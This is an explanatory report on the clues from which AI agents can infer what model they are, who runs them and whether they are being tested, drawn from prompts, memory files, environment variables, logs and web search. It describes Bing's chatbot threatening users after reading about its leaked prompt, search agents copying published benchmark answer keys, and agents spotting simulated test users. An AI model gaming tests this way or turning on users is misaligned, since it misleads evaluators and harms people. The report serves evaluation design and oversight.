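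The same code adds the user's e-mail address to the context if it has one. An address at a company's domain usually reveals the operator, or at least the user's employer. Aident AI's *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?* describes a July 2026 user report that Claude Code then used a personal address in commits, overriding the anonymous one already set. Anthropic has not confirmed whether it intended this.

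### Files that carry over between sessions

A harness can also give a model notes from its own past. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied it as forensic investigators would. They read its code, ran it in a virtual machine, and compared copies of the disk before and after each action. Several of its files tell the agent about itself and its surroundings:

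- `IDENTITY.md` contains the agent's name, avatar and "creature type".
- `SOUL.md` contains its personality, core truths and safety boundaries.
- `TOOLS.md` contains details of the particular installation, such as the names of servers it can log in to.
- `USER.md` contains what the agent has learned about its user, such as their time zone and current projects.
- `MEMORY.md` contains long-term notes, while separate dated logs contain notes from each day.

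`IDENTITY.md` may reveal little about the four facts because it describes a persona, while a separate settings file records the underlying language model. The owner can change the model and keep the persona, so an agent could know its name and creature type but not which model it is. The server names in `TOOLS.md` and the projects in `USER.md` are more likely to identify the operator.

Suppose that on Monday the agent logs in to a server named after a company, and the user asks it to remember the server. The agent adds a note to that day's log. On Tuesday, it reads the two most recent logs, as instructed, so it learns the company's name before it starts work, even if the server was renamed overnight. Once there are two newer logs, the agent no longer reads Monday's routinely, but it may still find the note by searching its memory. If the note is also in `MEMORY.md`, OpenClaw adds it directly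 to the system prompt.

OpenClaw already withholds some of this from sub-agents, the temporary helpers that take on part of a task. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* (2026), their shorter prompt leaves out the sections on memory recall and the user's identity, but keeps those on the workspace, the sandbox, the date and the runtime (the software environment the agent runs in).

Notes of this kind can strongly affect later behaviour. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested five Claude models on the same 200 scenarios, with and without memory. Every model took more unsafe actions when it had notes from earlier interactions. With notes, the rate of unsafe actions ranged from about 5% for Fable 5 to about 80% for Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that a clue in a memory file could affect what an agent does long after the clue's original source is gone, though the experiment was not about identity.

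### A chemistry assistant without a name

Suppose a chemistry assistant's prompt begins, "You are Beaker, an AI assistant made by Norvane." The operator deletes that line and leaves the rest. In this invented example, the remaining lines still reveal a good deal:

| Remaining line | What it suggests | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Help chemists at the Basel site plan syntheses. | An employer with a laboratory in Basel | Yes, except for the site |
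| Write molecules as SMILES and format answers in Markdown. | A chat window that displays formatted text | SMILES, a way to write molecules as text, is useful; Markdown is for display |
| `search_reactions` finds published reactions; `check_stock` lists chemicals in Building 4. | Access to a company's stock records | Yes, except for the building |
| Today is 14 September 2026. Your knowledge ends in January 2026. | A language model, and roughly which version | Rarely |
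| Refuse requests for controlled substances and refer users to the safety office. | A workplace product | The rule matters, but a separate filter could enforce it |
| For higher limits, suggest the Team plan. | A commercial product with paid plans | No |
| The user is j.meier@valdor.example. | The likely operator | No |
| Call `submit_answer` within 20 steps. | Possibly a test | The harness can enforce the limit and collect an ordinary reply |

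The month in the knowledge date can by itself distinguish Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, whose prompts give January, May and June 2026 respectively. A model that did not know these dates might find them through a web search. Removing Basel would achieve little if the e-mail address stayed. The last line suggests a test, but the paid plan suggests ordinary use, so a model that noticed both might suspect that somebody had copied a real product's prompt into a test.

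If the operator cut the prompt to the request, the SMILES rule and short descriptions of the two chemistry tools, little in it would point to a particular company or model version. But the model could still infer that it is an AI, because the tool descriptions specify functions to call in structured text, and hardly anyone would send these to a human chemist. The operator could not easily prevent this inference without removing the tools.

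Anonymising more detailed material is harder. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) gave two models tasks comparing companies and found that anonymised text still revealed a lot about which companies they were. Without the names, a Qwen model made about 31 tool calls per task instead of 27 and got 31 of 48 tasks right instead of 36. A DeepSeek model also made more calls, but its accuracy did not change.

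Without its persona line, the chemistry assistant would probably give the underlying model's real name if a user asked what it was, as most models do when asked directly. The deleted line may have hidden that name by giving the model a different one to use, so removing a persona can make a model more likely to state its real identity.

Training helps much less with facts about a particular deployment. *When Your Agent Doesn't Know Its Own Name* (Bob, 2026) describes an agent that monitored a Twitter account and decided which messages to answer. It ignored a complaint about broken links addressed to @TimeToBuildBob because nothing in its prompt identified that account as its own. After the fix, whenever a message contained the handle, the program added a line telling the model that the account was "ours". The program looked only for the shorter name, so it would also wrongly add the line if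 somebody wrote to @TimeToBuildBobby. An agent that answers messages for an account needs to know which account that is, though a synthesis planner can do its work without knowing who runs it.

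## What do file paths, logs, error messages and API data give away?

Even if the operator of the chemistry assistant cuts its prompt to a few lines that name nobody, the programs the assistant runs still return environment artifacts such as file paths, settings, log entries and error messages. Each exists because a program or an engineer needs it, so the operator usually loses something useful by removing one.

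### Paths and settings

An operating system usually names each user's home folder after the account, and people name project folders after clients, products or teams. Programs print the full path to identify a file exactly, so if one of the assistant's scripts crashes, the error might include `/home/jmeier/valdor-synthesis/route.py`. This invented example contains an employee's name and probably the operator's. It doesn't identify the model, and a human chemist using the same computer would see it too.

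The operator can avoid this by running the assistant under a neutral account in a container, a packaged environment with its own file system. But any script that contains the old path will stop working, and engineers reading the assistant's error reports will have to work out which real files they refer to.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps such paths from the agent. The agent interviews a customer, played by a language model, and then builds another AI agent for a business. The test's software gives the agent a task description that contains only approved fields. It keeps each database's name, type and description but removes the location, which can contain paths on the host computer. Approving fields is safer than forbidding them, because a field that nobody thought about is left out. The software then scans the result for forbidden markers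 and aborts the run if it finds one. The agent can still reach the data over the network or through a read-only folder.

*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues the files that the coding agents Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity keep on a user's computer, mostly in folders such as `.codex` and `.claude`. The settings show which models the user has configured and uses most. Sign-in data may contain an e-mail address and identifiers for the user's organisation. Kramer wrote for security teams concerned about intruders, but an agent that runs commands under the user's account may also be able to open these files.

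Folder names can also mislead a model about what it is. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that one of Claude Code's settings files is kept in the project and shared with everyone who works on it. If one of them uses Codex instead, OpenAI's model will find a `.claude` folder there.

### Variables that mark an agent's commands

An environment variable is a named value that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Several coding agents use one to mark every command they run. Google's Gemini CLI sets `GEMINI_CLI` to 1 so that scripts can detect it, according to Mintlify's copy of the documentation. Claude Code does the same with `CLAUDECODE`, according to a copy of *Environment variables*.

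A program that checks for these markers could skip its usual questions when no person is there to answer, and some developers want to count how often agents use their software. The code of Google's operating system Fuchsia (2026) includes a function that checks a list of environment variables and reports an agent as soon as it finds one with a value. Fuchsia's *Move agent env variables to common location* describes a shared list that lets two of the project's command-line tools check whether an AI agent started them. In May 2026 the list had three entries, one for Gemini CLI and two for Antigravity.

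An agent can read the same variables with an ordinary command. In *feat: add detection for Gemini CLI*, a code change on GitLab, a developer tested the detection by having Gemini CLI look up its own marker. An agent working on Fuchsia could also read the list. If its training had never covered `ANTIGRAVITY_AGENT`, it could learn from the list that a program with this variable is running under an AI agent.

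Some markers are more specific and name the product. The web-hosting company Vercel promotes a single variable, `AI_AGENT`, as a standard for all such tools. *is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, a detection library, recognises thirty product names in this variable. One of its examples, `claude-code_2-1-201_agent`, also includes the harness version.

All of these identify the harness, but they are weaker evidence of which model is running. Cursor runs models from several companies, and Claude Code can send its requests through a gateway to another provider. The variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` is more direct evidence because it is used to select the model.

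According to Anthropic, a Claude Code settings file can add an environment variable but cannot remove one that the user's shell has already supplied. The user can only set it to an empty value, and the programs that Claude Code starts still inherit it. Fuchsia's function would ignore the empty variable, but an agent that listed its variables would still see the name. Anthropic's example is `CLAUDE_CODE_USE_VERTEX`, which points to both the harness and Google's cloud service. An operator can delete such a variable before starting the harness, but Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE` again in every shell it opens.

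### Commit credits and old transcripts

Claude Code normally ends its commit messages with a line that credits Claude as co-author and gives an Anthropic e-mail address. The credit helps reviewers see which changes a machine wrote. Some harnesses put recent commits into the context at the start of a session, so a model may read the credit before it runs any commands.

A credit in a commit message is evidence about whoever made that commit. The agent reading it could be a newer Claude or another company's model. It can learn about itself from the credit only by assuming that the project still uses the same system. That assumption is reasonable if the name appears on hundreds of recent commits. But if a setting adds the credit automatically, hundreds of credits are little more evidence than one.

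An operator can easily turn the credit off for future commits, but removing it from past ones is harder. In git, a commit's identifier depends on its message and on the commits before it, so editing an old message changes the identifier of every later commit, and colleagues' copies of the repository no longer match.

Transcripts of earlier runs are more detailed. Gruber and Hilgert call OpenClaw's transcripts the richest source of evidence in the system. They contain the conversation, the model's reasoning and its tool calls, and the accompanying records include the working folder and any change of model or provider. OpenClaw also keeps backups of its main settings file, so the name of a replaced model can stay on the disk. Unlike memory files, these files are not meant for the agent, but an agent with access to their folder could read them all.

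Without transcripts, the operator could not resume an old conversation or find out afterwards what the agent did. The operator would lose much less by moving them somewhere the agent can't access than by deleting them, provided that the harness can still read them.

### A telling file name

A log's name alone can reveal more than an agent should know. In AppSci-Bench, the agent can write to its own log files but cannot see the folder that holds all the logs from the run. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the name of one file in that folder, `events-usersim.jsonl`, would reveal that the customer is simulated, and the agent could then infer that it was in a test.

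They seem to have missed the same clue elsewhere. When they run the test with Claude Code or Codex instead of their own harness, the agent contacts the customer through an operation called `talk_to_usersim`. Their own harness calls it `talk_to_user`, but the paper's description of that tool mentions "the simulated customer". If the agent receives the same description, it can tell that the customer is simulated even with the log hidden.

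The researchers also searched everything the agent could see for suspicious strings, and a person then checked each match. None of the 348 matches across the seven tasks was a real leak. For instance, the search had flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had invented. The search is good evidence that the answers stayed hidden. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could not tell it was in a test, because the search could find only the strings somebody thought to include, and those seem to have been chosen to catch leaked answers and privileged files.

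### Does a model recognise its own unsigned writing?

A transcript can still show a model's style after an operator deletes every name from it. If a model can recognise its own writing, it could use such a transcript to infer which model has been working on the computer and is probably working there now.

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues asked models to recognise their own summaries. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time without any special training, according to *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026). Others soon disputed that models could recognise their own writing. In a test by Davidson and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it.

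*Know Thyself?* included a yes-or-no test of whether a model had written a given text. The texts came from ten models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Most models scored below this, and many hardly ever claimed a text as their own.

Barkhordar and Thapa corrected for this trap in their test of computer code. They showed each model one solution at a time and asked whether it was the author. A third of the solutions were its own. They then calculated

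balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own solutions accepted + share of others' solutions rejected).

A model that always answers "no" scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, the same as guessing. Five models scored between 49% and 58% on three sets of programming problems.

They also asked models to pick their own solution from a pair, and accuracy varied widely, mostly with length. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. GPT-5, which writes long, well-documented code, chose correctly against Grok 4 Fast 82% of the time. Against GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 usually claimed GPT-5's code as their own and were right only about 31% of the time.

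Barkhordar and Thapa also found that they had accidentally given models a clue in a related task. They told models who the two authors were and asked which solution one of them had written. An early version of the prompt listed the names in the same order as the solutions, and most models scored 86% to 99% from the order alone. After the researchers fixed this, the best score was 82%, on a pair where choosing by length alone would have scored 89%.

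When the researchers stripped out comments and renamed variables, ten of twelve repeated results fell to chance. A classifier trained for the task could still separate most pairs, so the code contained evidence of its author that the models were not using.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found more evidence that models can recognise their own text. It tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. It also found that models tend to identify text as their own when they rate it highly. A model could distinguish its own text from a weaker model's almost perfectly, yet do worse than chance when the other model was stronger. The researchers then estimated how well each model would do against an equally capable one. On this measure, 19 of 23 model configurations were still reliably above chance when judging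 a single text from outside, the test format closest to reading a log. None was more than five percentage points from chance when the text appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

St. Amand and colleagues concluded that some models have a practical ability to recognise themselves. They also showed that training three smaller models in one format improved their performance in others, so a developer could strengthen the ability without meaning to. But in all of these tests, researchers asked the models directly about authorship, whereas an agent reading a log to find a bug has no particular reason to consider who wrote it.

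A model's internal activations may be better evidence of whether it wrote a text than its answers are. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used a classifier on these activations to tell a model's own summaries from human ones, and found useful signals throughout the network. But a model may not use these signals when it answers, and researchers can override them. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment on a small Llama model in which adjusting one activation pattern made the model claim or deny having written arbitrary texts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* suggests that models recognise their output partly by comparing it with what they had intended to write. That could help a model recognise its reply from earlier in the same conversation, but probably not its output in a log from last week, because it no longer has access to those intentions.

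For now, a model reading an unsigned log seems more likely to recognise that an AI has been at work than to identify which one. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. But when researchers asked five of them to name the model without a list of candidates, the three strongest attributed almost everything by Kimi K3 to Claude. An agent running on Claude might therefore mistake an unsigned Kimi transcript for its own.

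An operator could have another model paraphrase old logs to disguise their author. But engineers would lose the exact wording, which they often need to trace a fault, and the paraphrase would carry the second model's style.

### Errors and API data

An error message has to be specific to be useful. It may include a file path, a library version or a server name, and the agent often needs these details to fix the fault. In AppSci-Bench, for example, the software that deploys the finished product is designed to return errors that the agent can act on.

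A reply from a model provider's API can reveal even more. Along with the generated text, it usually includes a field that names the model. Its headers, which are lines of technical information, may identify the customer's organisation. The harness normally extracts the text and discards the rest, so the model doesn't see these details.

This changes when the agent runs a program that calls a model. Agents in AppSci-Bench have reason to do so because they build and test other agents. If a test script prints the whole reply, the tool output will include the model's name. This is the name of the model the script called, which may not be the model running the agent. Many providers also list the models available to an account. The list is weaker evidence about the agent's own identity, but it may include newer models than the agent knows about.

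Provider data can also reach the context when the harness passes on an error unedited. For example, if a sub-agent exceeds the operator's usage limit and the harness forwards the provider's message to the main agent, the message may name the model or identify the organisation whose limit applies. The error from a failed connection may quote the address, and Anthropic's default address for Claude on Amazon's cloud contains the developer's name and the region of the data centre.

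The harness could replace a rate-limit message with an instruction to try again in thirty seconds, and keep the original in a log for the engineers. Replacing errors this way would work for the chemistry assistant, but not for an agent writing software that calls models, because that agent may need to see that it has misspelled a model's name.

When a website refuses a request, the error may name the crawler it blocked, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. This is much stronger evidence of which crawler made the request than the file of rules that many sites publish for automated visitors, which lists AI crawlers by name but is the same for every visitor. However, some agents get web pages through an outside search company, so the error may name that company's crawler instead.

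If the harness replaces a site's refusal with a notice that the page is unavailable, the agent cannot tell whether the site forbids AI visitors or is temporarily down. It may keep trying or look for a copy elsewhere, against the site owner's wishes.

### A second Claude behind a function

In the summer of 2025, security consultant Max Andreacchi asked Claude about the system it was running on. His account, SpecterOps' *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), describes how Claude ran small pieces of code in a sandbox and examined the errors, which suggested that the code was running in a restricted web browser. Claude also mentioned a function called `window.claude.complete`. When it called this function, a second instance of Claude answered.

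The first Claude reported that the second was Claude Sonnet 4, with knowledge up to January 2025, no tools and no memory between calls. The second believed it was talking to a human through one of Anthropic's apps. When the first Claude explained the situation, the second was willing to collaborate.

The basic finding is credible because Anthropic had publicly documented the function, and a function for calling a model would be expected to return a model's reply. Most of the other details rest on what Claude said about itself in response to leading questions. Andreacchi describes his own approach as manipulative and warns that models tend to tell people what they want to hear.

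He repeated the test in separate chats to check that Claude wasn't making things up, and had Claude run code to check that it wasn't just talking to itself. He reports that in the later chats Claude inferred that a second Claude existed without any leading questions, but he had begun those chats by naming the function, which has "claude" in its name. At one point the first Claude concluded that messages could travel in only one direction, even though it had been reading the replies. This is one consultant's account on his employer's blog, with transcripts but no independent replication.

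The second Claude made its mistake because it received a message with no history, and such messages usually come from people. The first Claude learned somewhat more, since a sandbox with a built-in route to Claude probably belongs to Anthropic or one of its customers. But it could not safely conclude that it was the same version as the model that answered.

### What removal costs

| Trace | Why it exists | What it can reveal | Cost of removing it |
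|---|---|---|---|
| User and project names in paths | Programs need to locate files | The operator or its staff | Scripts with fixed paths break; errors are harder to match to real files |
| An agent's settings folder | The harness stores its configuration there | The harness, the configured models, sometimes the operator | The harness loses its settings, unless it can read them from somewhere the agent cannot |
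| Variables such as `GEMINI_CLI` | Other programs adapt to agents or count them | That the system is an AI, and which harness runs it | Those programs treat the agent as a person |
| Commit credits | Reviewers want to know which changes a machine wrote | The model or developer behind earlier work | Reviewers lose the record; editing old commits disrupts colleagues' copies |
| Transcripts of earlier runs | Users resume conversations; engineers investigate faults | The model, the provider and the operator's projects | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |
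| Telling names of files or operations | Engineers label things for their own use | That the system is in a test | Little, if engineers rename everything consistently |
| Unsigned text by a model | Earlier work leaves it behind | That an AI has worked there; less reliably, which one | Paraphrasing loses the exact wording and adds another model's style |
| Detailed error messages | The agent or an engineer has to fix the fault | Paths, software versions, servers, sometimes the developer | The agent fixes fewer faults |
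| Model fields and model lists | Programs need to select a model and confirm which one replied | The model a script called, or those the operator can use | Software that calls models is harder to write and test |
| Rate-limit messages | Customers need to know which limit they have reached | The model or the operator's account | Little, if the agent still learns how long to wait |
| Refusals that name a crawler | Website owners want to keep certain visitors out | The developer, or an outside search company | The agent may keep trying a site that has refused it |
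| A function that calls a model | Programs in the sandbox can use AI | The likely developer | Those programs stop working |

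## What can web search tell a system about itself?

An agent's search tool returns text by journalists, customers, critics and other AI systems, and some of it may be about the agent. Unlike most of the file paths, logs and settings around the agent, web pages are generally on computers that its operator doesn't control.

Web search can give a model the announcement of its own release, the first reviews, and reports of faults that users found later. The model's training data cannot include these because developers collect the data before they release the model.

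### The oracle in the newspapers

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes imagines an oracle that has provided the cure for cancer and can still read the internet but not post to it. The newspapers are full of stories about the famous oracle in Mexico. The oracle adds this machine to its world model, as it would any other important news, and tries to predict what the machine will do. It may also read its own source code. Its predictions will be imperfect, because a perfect model of itself would have to contain a model of that model, and so on without end.

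People now ask the oracle for the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures Alzheimer's disease. It may answer that scientists in Mexico learn of a treatment from their own oracle. Byrnes noted that if the first oracle predicted that the one in Mexico would give manipulative answers, its scenario might contain one, even though it had no aim of manipulating anyone itself. He thought this extremely unlikely, because that prediction would be an oddly specific error with no obvious source. As a precaution, people could ask for a cure found by a group with no access to AI oracles.

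This oracle could know almost everything about itself except that it is the oracle in the story. To conclude "this is me", it would need a fact about itself to compare with the story. In the comments, Byrnes gave an example of a belief that would be enough: "I am a predictive world-model", probably running on hardware somewhere. A system with that belief could search the news for an AI project that fits. Byrnes wanted to build systems that never form that belief. Today's agents usually start with much more, since their prompts often give them a name they can easily match with a headline.

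### Bing reads about Sydney

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a Bing chatbot that could draw on live search results. Within days, a student named Kevin Liu got it to reveal its system prompt. The lines that Willison (2023) published describe the chatbot as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing Search, with the internal alias Sydney, and forbid it to disclose the alias. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real, according to BGR.

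The prompt therefore identified the product and its operator, and left little doubt that the system was an AI. Microsoft wrote the prompt before the leak, so it did not mention the leak. The model could not have learned about the leak in training either because, according to Winaero, OpenAI had trained it on data up to 2021.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, also extracted the rules and posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reports that the chatbot correctly listed his public details and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". NDTV quotes a similar reply: "You and Kevin Liu hacked my prompt".

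The chatbot almost certainly got this from the web, because the leak was so recent. By saying "my", it treated the leak as being about itself, which Byrnes's oracle could not do. Pages about the leak described an attack on a Microsoft chatbot codenamed Sydney, and the model's own prompt contained the same names.

A model without a name might still identify itself by searching for an unusual sentence from its own prompt and finding a page that attributes the sentence to a particular product. Such pages are now common, because some developers publish their prompts and users leak others. The rules that von Hagen posted, for example, were also in the chatbot's context.

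The Bing chatbot could recognize that a story was about itself and still reject it. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents, describes a Reddit user who asked the chatbot to read an article about extracting its prompt. It replied that it did not use "prompt-based learning" and was immune to such attacks, although people had already extracted the prompt. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports that it also argued with many users who told it the year was 2023. Access to current information evidently did not guarantee that the model would prefer that information to what it had learned in training.

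The best-known exchange was with an Associated Press reporter. *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the agency's story as published by NBC DFW, reports that the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler. The chatbot also wrote that the agency's reporting threatened its identity and existence.

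There is little evidence that the coverage provoked the hostility. In a transcript from WFAE (2023), an NPR journalist who interviewed the reporter said that the insults began only after he asked whether Microsoft should shut the chatbot down. Axios pointed out that the model had learned from vast amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of anger. These conversations are good evidence that a chatbot can apply a news story to itself, but much weaker evidence that doing so changed its behaviour.

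Microsoft gave a different explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week. It said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that the model tended to reply in the user's tone. It did not mention articles about the chatbot. Long chats cannot be the whole explanation, because the Associated Press had received defensive replies after only a handful of questions.

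B&T's *Microsoft Hits The Brakes On Bing AI Chatbot* reports that Microsoft then limited the number of turns in its chats. According to Gizmodo, the company later made the chatbot end conversations about its feelings. Neither measure removed the articles from the chatbot's search results. In fact, the blog post announced plans to quadruple the "grounding data" that Microsoft sent to the model for some factual questions.

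### Grok looks up its surname

In July 2025, xAI described two faults in Grok 4 in a statement that Willison quotes. Grok had no surname, so when a user asked for it, Grok searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it could identify itself as xAI's Grok 4, so it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said about the topic.

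Grok thus had its name, version and developer before it searched. This information probably came from its prompt, as it would have for Grok 3, though xAI did not give the source. In the surname case, search added a false detail to a correct identity. In the other case, Grok used this identity information to choose whose opinions to look up. Willison thought this behaviour was probably unintended and suggested that Grok might have "a weird sense of identity".

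xAI responded by changing the prompt. One new line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. Another covered questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. It warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

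The 2025 instruction relies on the model to filter its own sources. It may keep a meme out of Grok's answers, but it applies only to questions about Grok, so a search on another subject could still return the meme. The instructions also name Grok, its developer and its owner, so the model can learn from them what it is and who runs it. A model that did not know its owner could have made a good guess from an earlier filter. Screenshots in VentureBeat show a Grok 3 prompt with an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

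### Finding the test while taking it

Search can also reveal that a system is in a test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), by Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, examines what happens when a search agent answers questions from a published test. If somebody has posted the questions online with the answers, the agent can find the answer key while it works. The researchers call this search-time contamination.

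The researchers ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three tests: Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has 4,326 factual questions; and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that each agent answered four times. They logged every source the agents retrieved. Some sources came from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. A question counted as contaminated if a source's address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

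| Test | Share of answers with a contaminated source |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% to 3.44% |
| SimpleQA | 0.99% to 1.20% |
| GPQA | 1.90% to 4.15% |

The check was crude. It missed copies on other websites or under other names. Since it looked for Humanity's Last Exam by the letters "hle", it would also have flagged a Hugging Face dataset with "athletes" in its name.

Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they had found the dataset. One agent compared its own calculation with the posted answer and chose the posted one. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research, the most thorough of the three agents, scored over 20 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the others. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that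 the agents had been copying.

The study did not measure whether the agents realised they were being tested, and the researchers left that question to future work. But an agent that finds its exact question in a dataset named after an exam has strong evidence that it is being tested. A curious user could have pasted in the question, though this is rare compared with how often developers run such tests.

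Blocking all of Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, partly because this affected so few questions. Han and colleagues suspected that papers, blogs and mirror sites also contained useful copies or close variants. The original publishers may be unable to prevent this. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were already behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had downloaded the questions and reposted them without restrictions. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker that publishers add so that developers can find the data and exclude it from training.

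A blocklist can stop a known source, but not a copy that nobody has listed. Its value also depends on the search tool. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, so blocking the site would have made little difference. The researchers recommend combining several imperfect protections, including filtering sources, searching the retrieved text for exact test questions, and reviewing the agents' logs.

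Hiding a model's identity is harder for an operator than hiding test questions, because a filter can look for the fixed wording of a test question, but a newspaper can describe a well-known chatbot in many ways. Blocking the model's name also removes useful pages. A filter for "Claude" would hide pages about Claude Monet and Claude Shannon, and one for "Gemini" would hide pages about a constellation and a series of space missions.

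### Why the problem grows with use

A system has hardly any reputation to discover until people use it. Once it has users, they post its answers, review it and report its faults. Search engines index these pages, and the system's own output starts to appear in search results.

It took only days for Bing's chatbot to react to news coverage of its own behavior. Ars Technica published an article about the chatbot's leaked prompt, then another about its reaction when users showed it the first. The chatbot responded to the second article by calling its author "the culprit and the enemy", according to Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, which was itself another page the chatbot could find.

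A month later, Bing told users that Google had shut down its chatbot Bard. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), James Vincent of The Verge traced the claim through a news article to a tweet in which Bard had said so, citing a joke on the forum Hacker News. Bard had repeated a false claim about itself from the web, and another company's chatbot then used its answer as evidence. The Grok meme seems to have spread in a similar way, since xAI described it as a meme in which Grok had named itself.

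Web search can give a system information about its past that it has no other way to get. When the Associated Press asked Bing's chatbot about its behaviour, it wrote that it did not recall a conversation with the agency. The agency had already reported the chatbot's insults by then, and a search could have found that reporting.

A small calculation shows how quickly growing coverage can defeat a filter. Suppose that one in every 1,000 pages an agent reads mentions the system it runs on, and that it reads 200 pages for a task. If the pages are independent, the chance that it meets at least one mention is

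1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If the system becomes ten times as prominent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A filter that catches nine out of ten pages mentioning the system only brings the chance back to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and real searches do not return random pages. An agent that researches AI companies will find far more mentions of itself than one that looks up melting points. It must still recognise that those mentions are about itself.

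Research on how test questions spread online can add to the problem. Han and colleagues warned that published search logs can spread test questions beyond their original source, but they released the complete logs of their own experiments on Hugging Face so that others could check the work. An agent that found these logs could read how earlier agents had behaved in the same test.

The growth of such coverage also weakens Byrnes's reassurance about manipulative answers. He saw no obvious reason for an oracle to predict manipulation from the machine in Mexico, but a few widely reported scandals would provide one. The oracle could then include manipulation in its predictions of that machine's answers without ever identifying the machine as itself.

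### Live search, snapshots and libraries

An operator can limit what a system learns about itself from web search by restricting the search tool to a frozen snapshot or a curated library. A frozen snapshot is a stored copy of part of the web from a certain date, and a curated library contains only documents that somebody has approved.

| Source | What it can still reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
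| Live search | The system's release, faults and reputation, copies of its prompt, and its own published output | New clues appear after the operator has checked |
| Snapshot from before the release | The developer, earlier models, announced plans, and traces of early trials | The information goes out of date |
| Curated library | Anything the approved documents mention, which in a scientific database may include credits to AI systems | Somebody has to choose the documents, and useful ones will be missing |

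The main advantage of a snapshot is that it stays the same. The operator can search it for clues before the agent does, and nobody can add a page afterwards. If the snapshot ends before the model's release, it cannot contain reviews of the model or news of its later faults.

A snapshot of the web taken before a system's release can still contain traces of that system. In November 2022, over two months before the new Bing became available, a user in India posted replies from a chatbot named Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature with that codename in India in late 2020. A snapshot from January 2023 would have left out the leaked rules and the hostile conversations, but it could have included the codename, which the model could have recognized as its own from its prompt.

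Han and colleagues came close to testing a snapshot when they used Perplexity's date filter to exclude pages published after each test's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, the agents scored lower than with unrestricted search but much higher than with no search. This suggests that later pages, perhaps including copies of the questions and commentary on them, had helped the agents. However, a live search with a date filter is less secure than a stored copy, because the filter relies on publication dates in each page's metadata and may let through pages that lack them.

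A snapshot may also give the agent a new clue. If the prompt contains today's date but every search result is at least a year old, a capable agent might suspect that somebody has restricted its access, possibly for a test. Removing the date from the prompt would make the gap harder to notice.

A curated library avoids more of these problems because it contains only approved documents, which also keeps out pages that nobody thought to block. But the selection can itself be a clue. If half the documents are one company's internal manuals, the agent can probably work out who runs it. A library of published reactions might be enough for the chemistry assistant, but an agent that reports on this morning's share prices needs live data.

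## Does it matter whether a system knows what it is and who runs it?

Knowledge about identity can change how a language model behaves, but most of the measured changes are small, and some go in opposite directions for different models. The most thorough study varied what models knew about the user, so it provides only indirect evidence about the effects of knowing about the operator.

### Recognising the user

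In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether models treat people differently when they recognise them. They mainly used Claude Code, where they gave the model the user's e-mail address and a memory file with the user's name and profession. They did this for 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers;
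- celebrities outside AI, such as actors and athletes;
- invented members of the American public, as a baseline.

Comparing the well-known AI figures with their invented colleagues separates the effect of a familiar name from the effect of an employer.

Claude then did four kinds of task in which the user's identity should make no difference. It chose what to do in a dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, graded an assistant's reply from 1 to 10, and answered requests that could be innocent or harmful. Claude received the same items for every user identity, about 100 per task.

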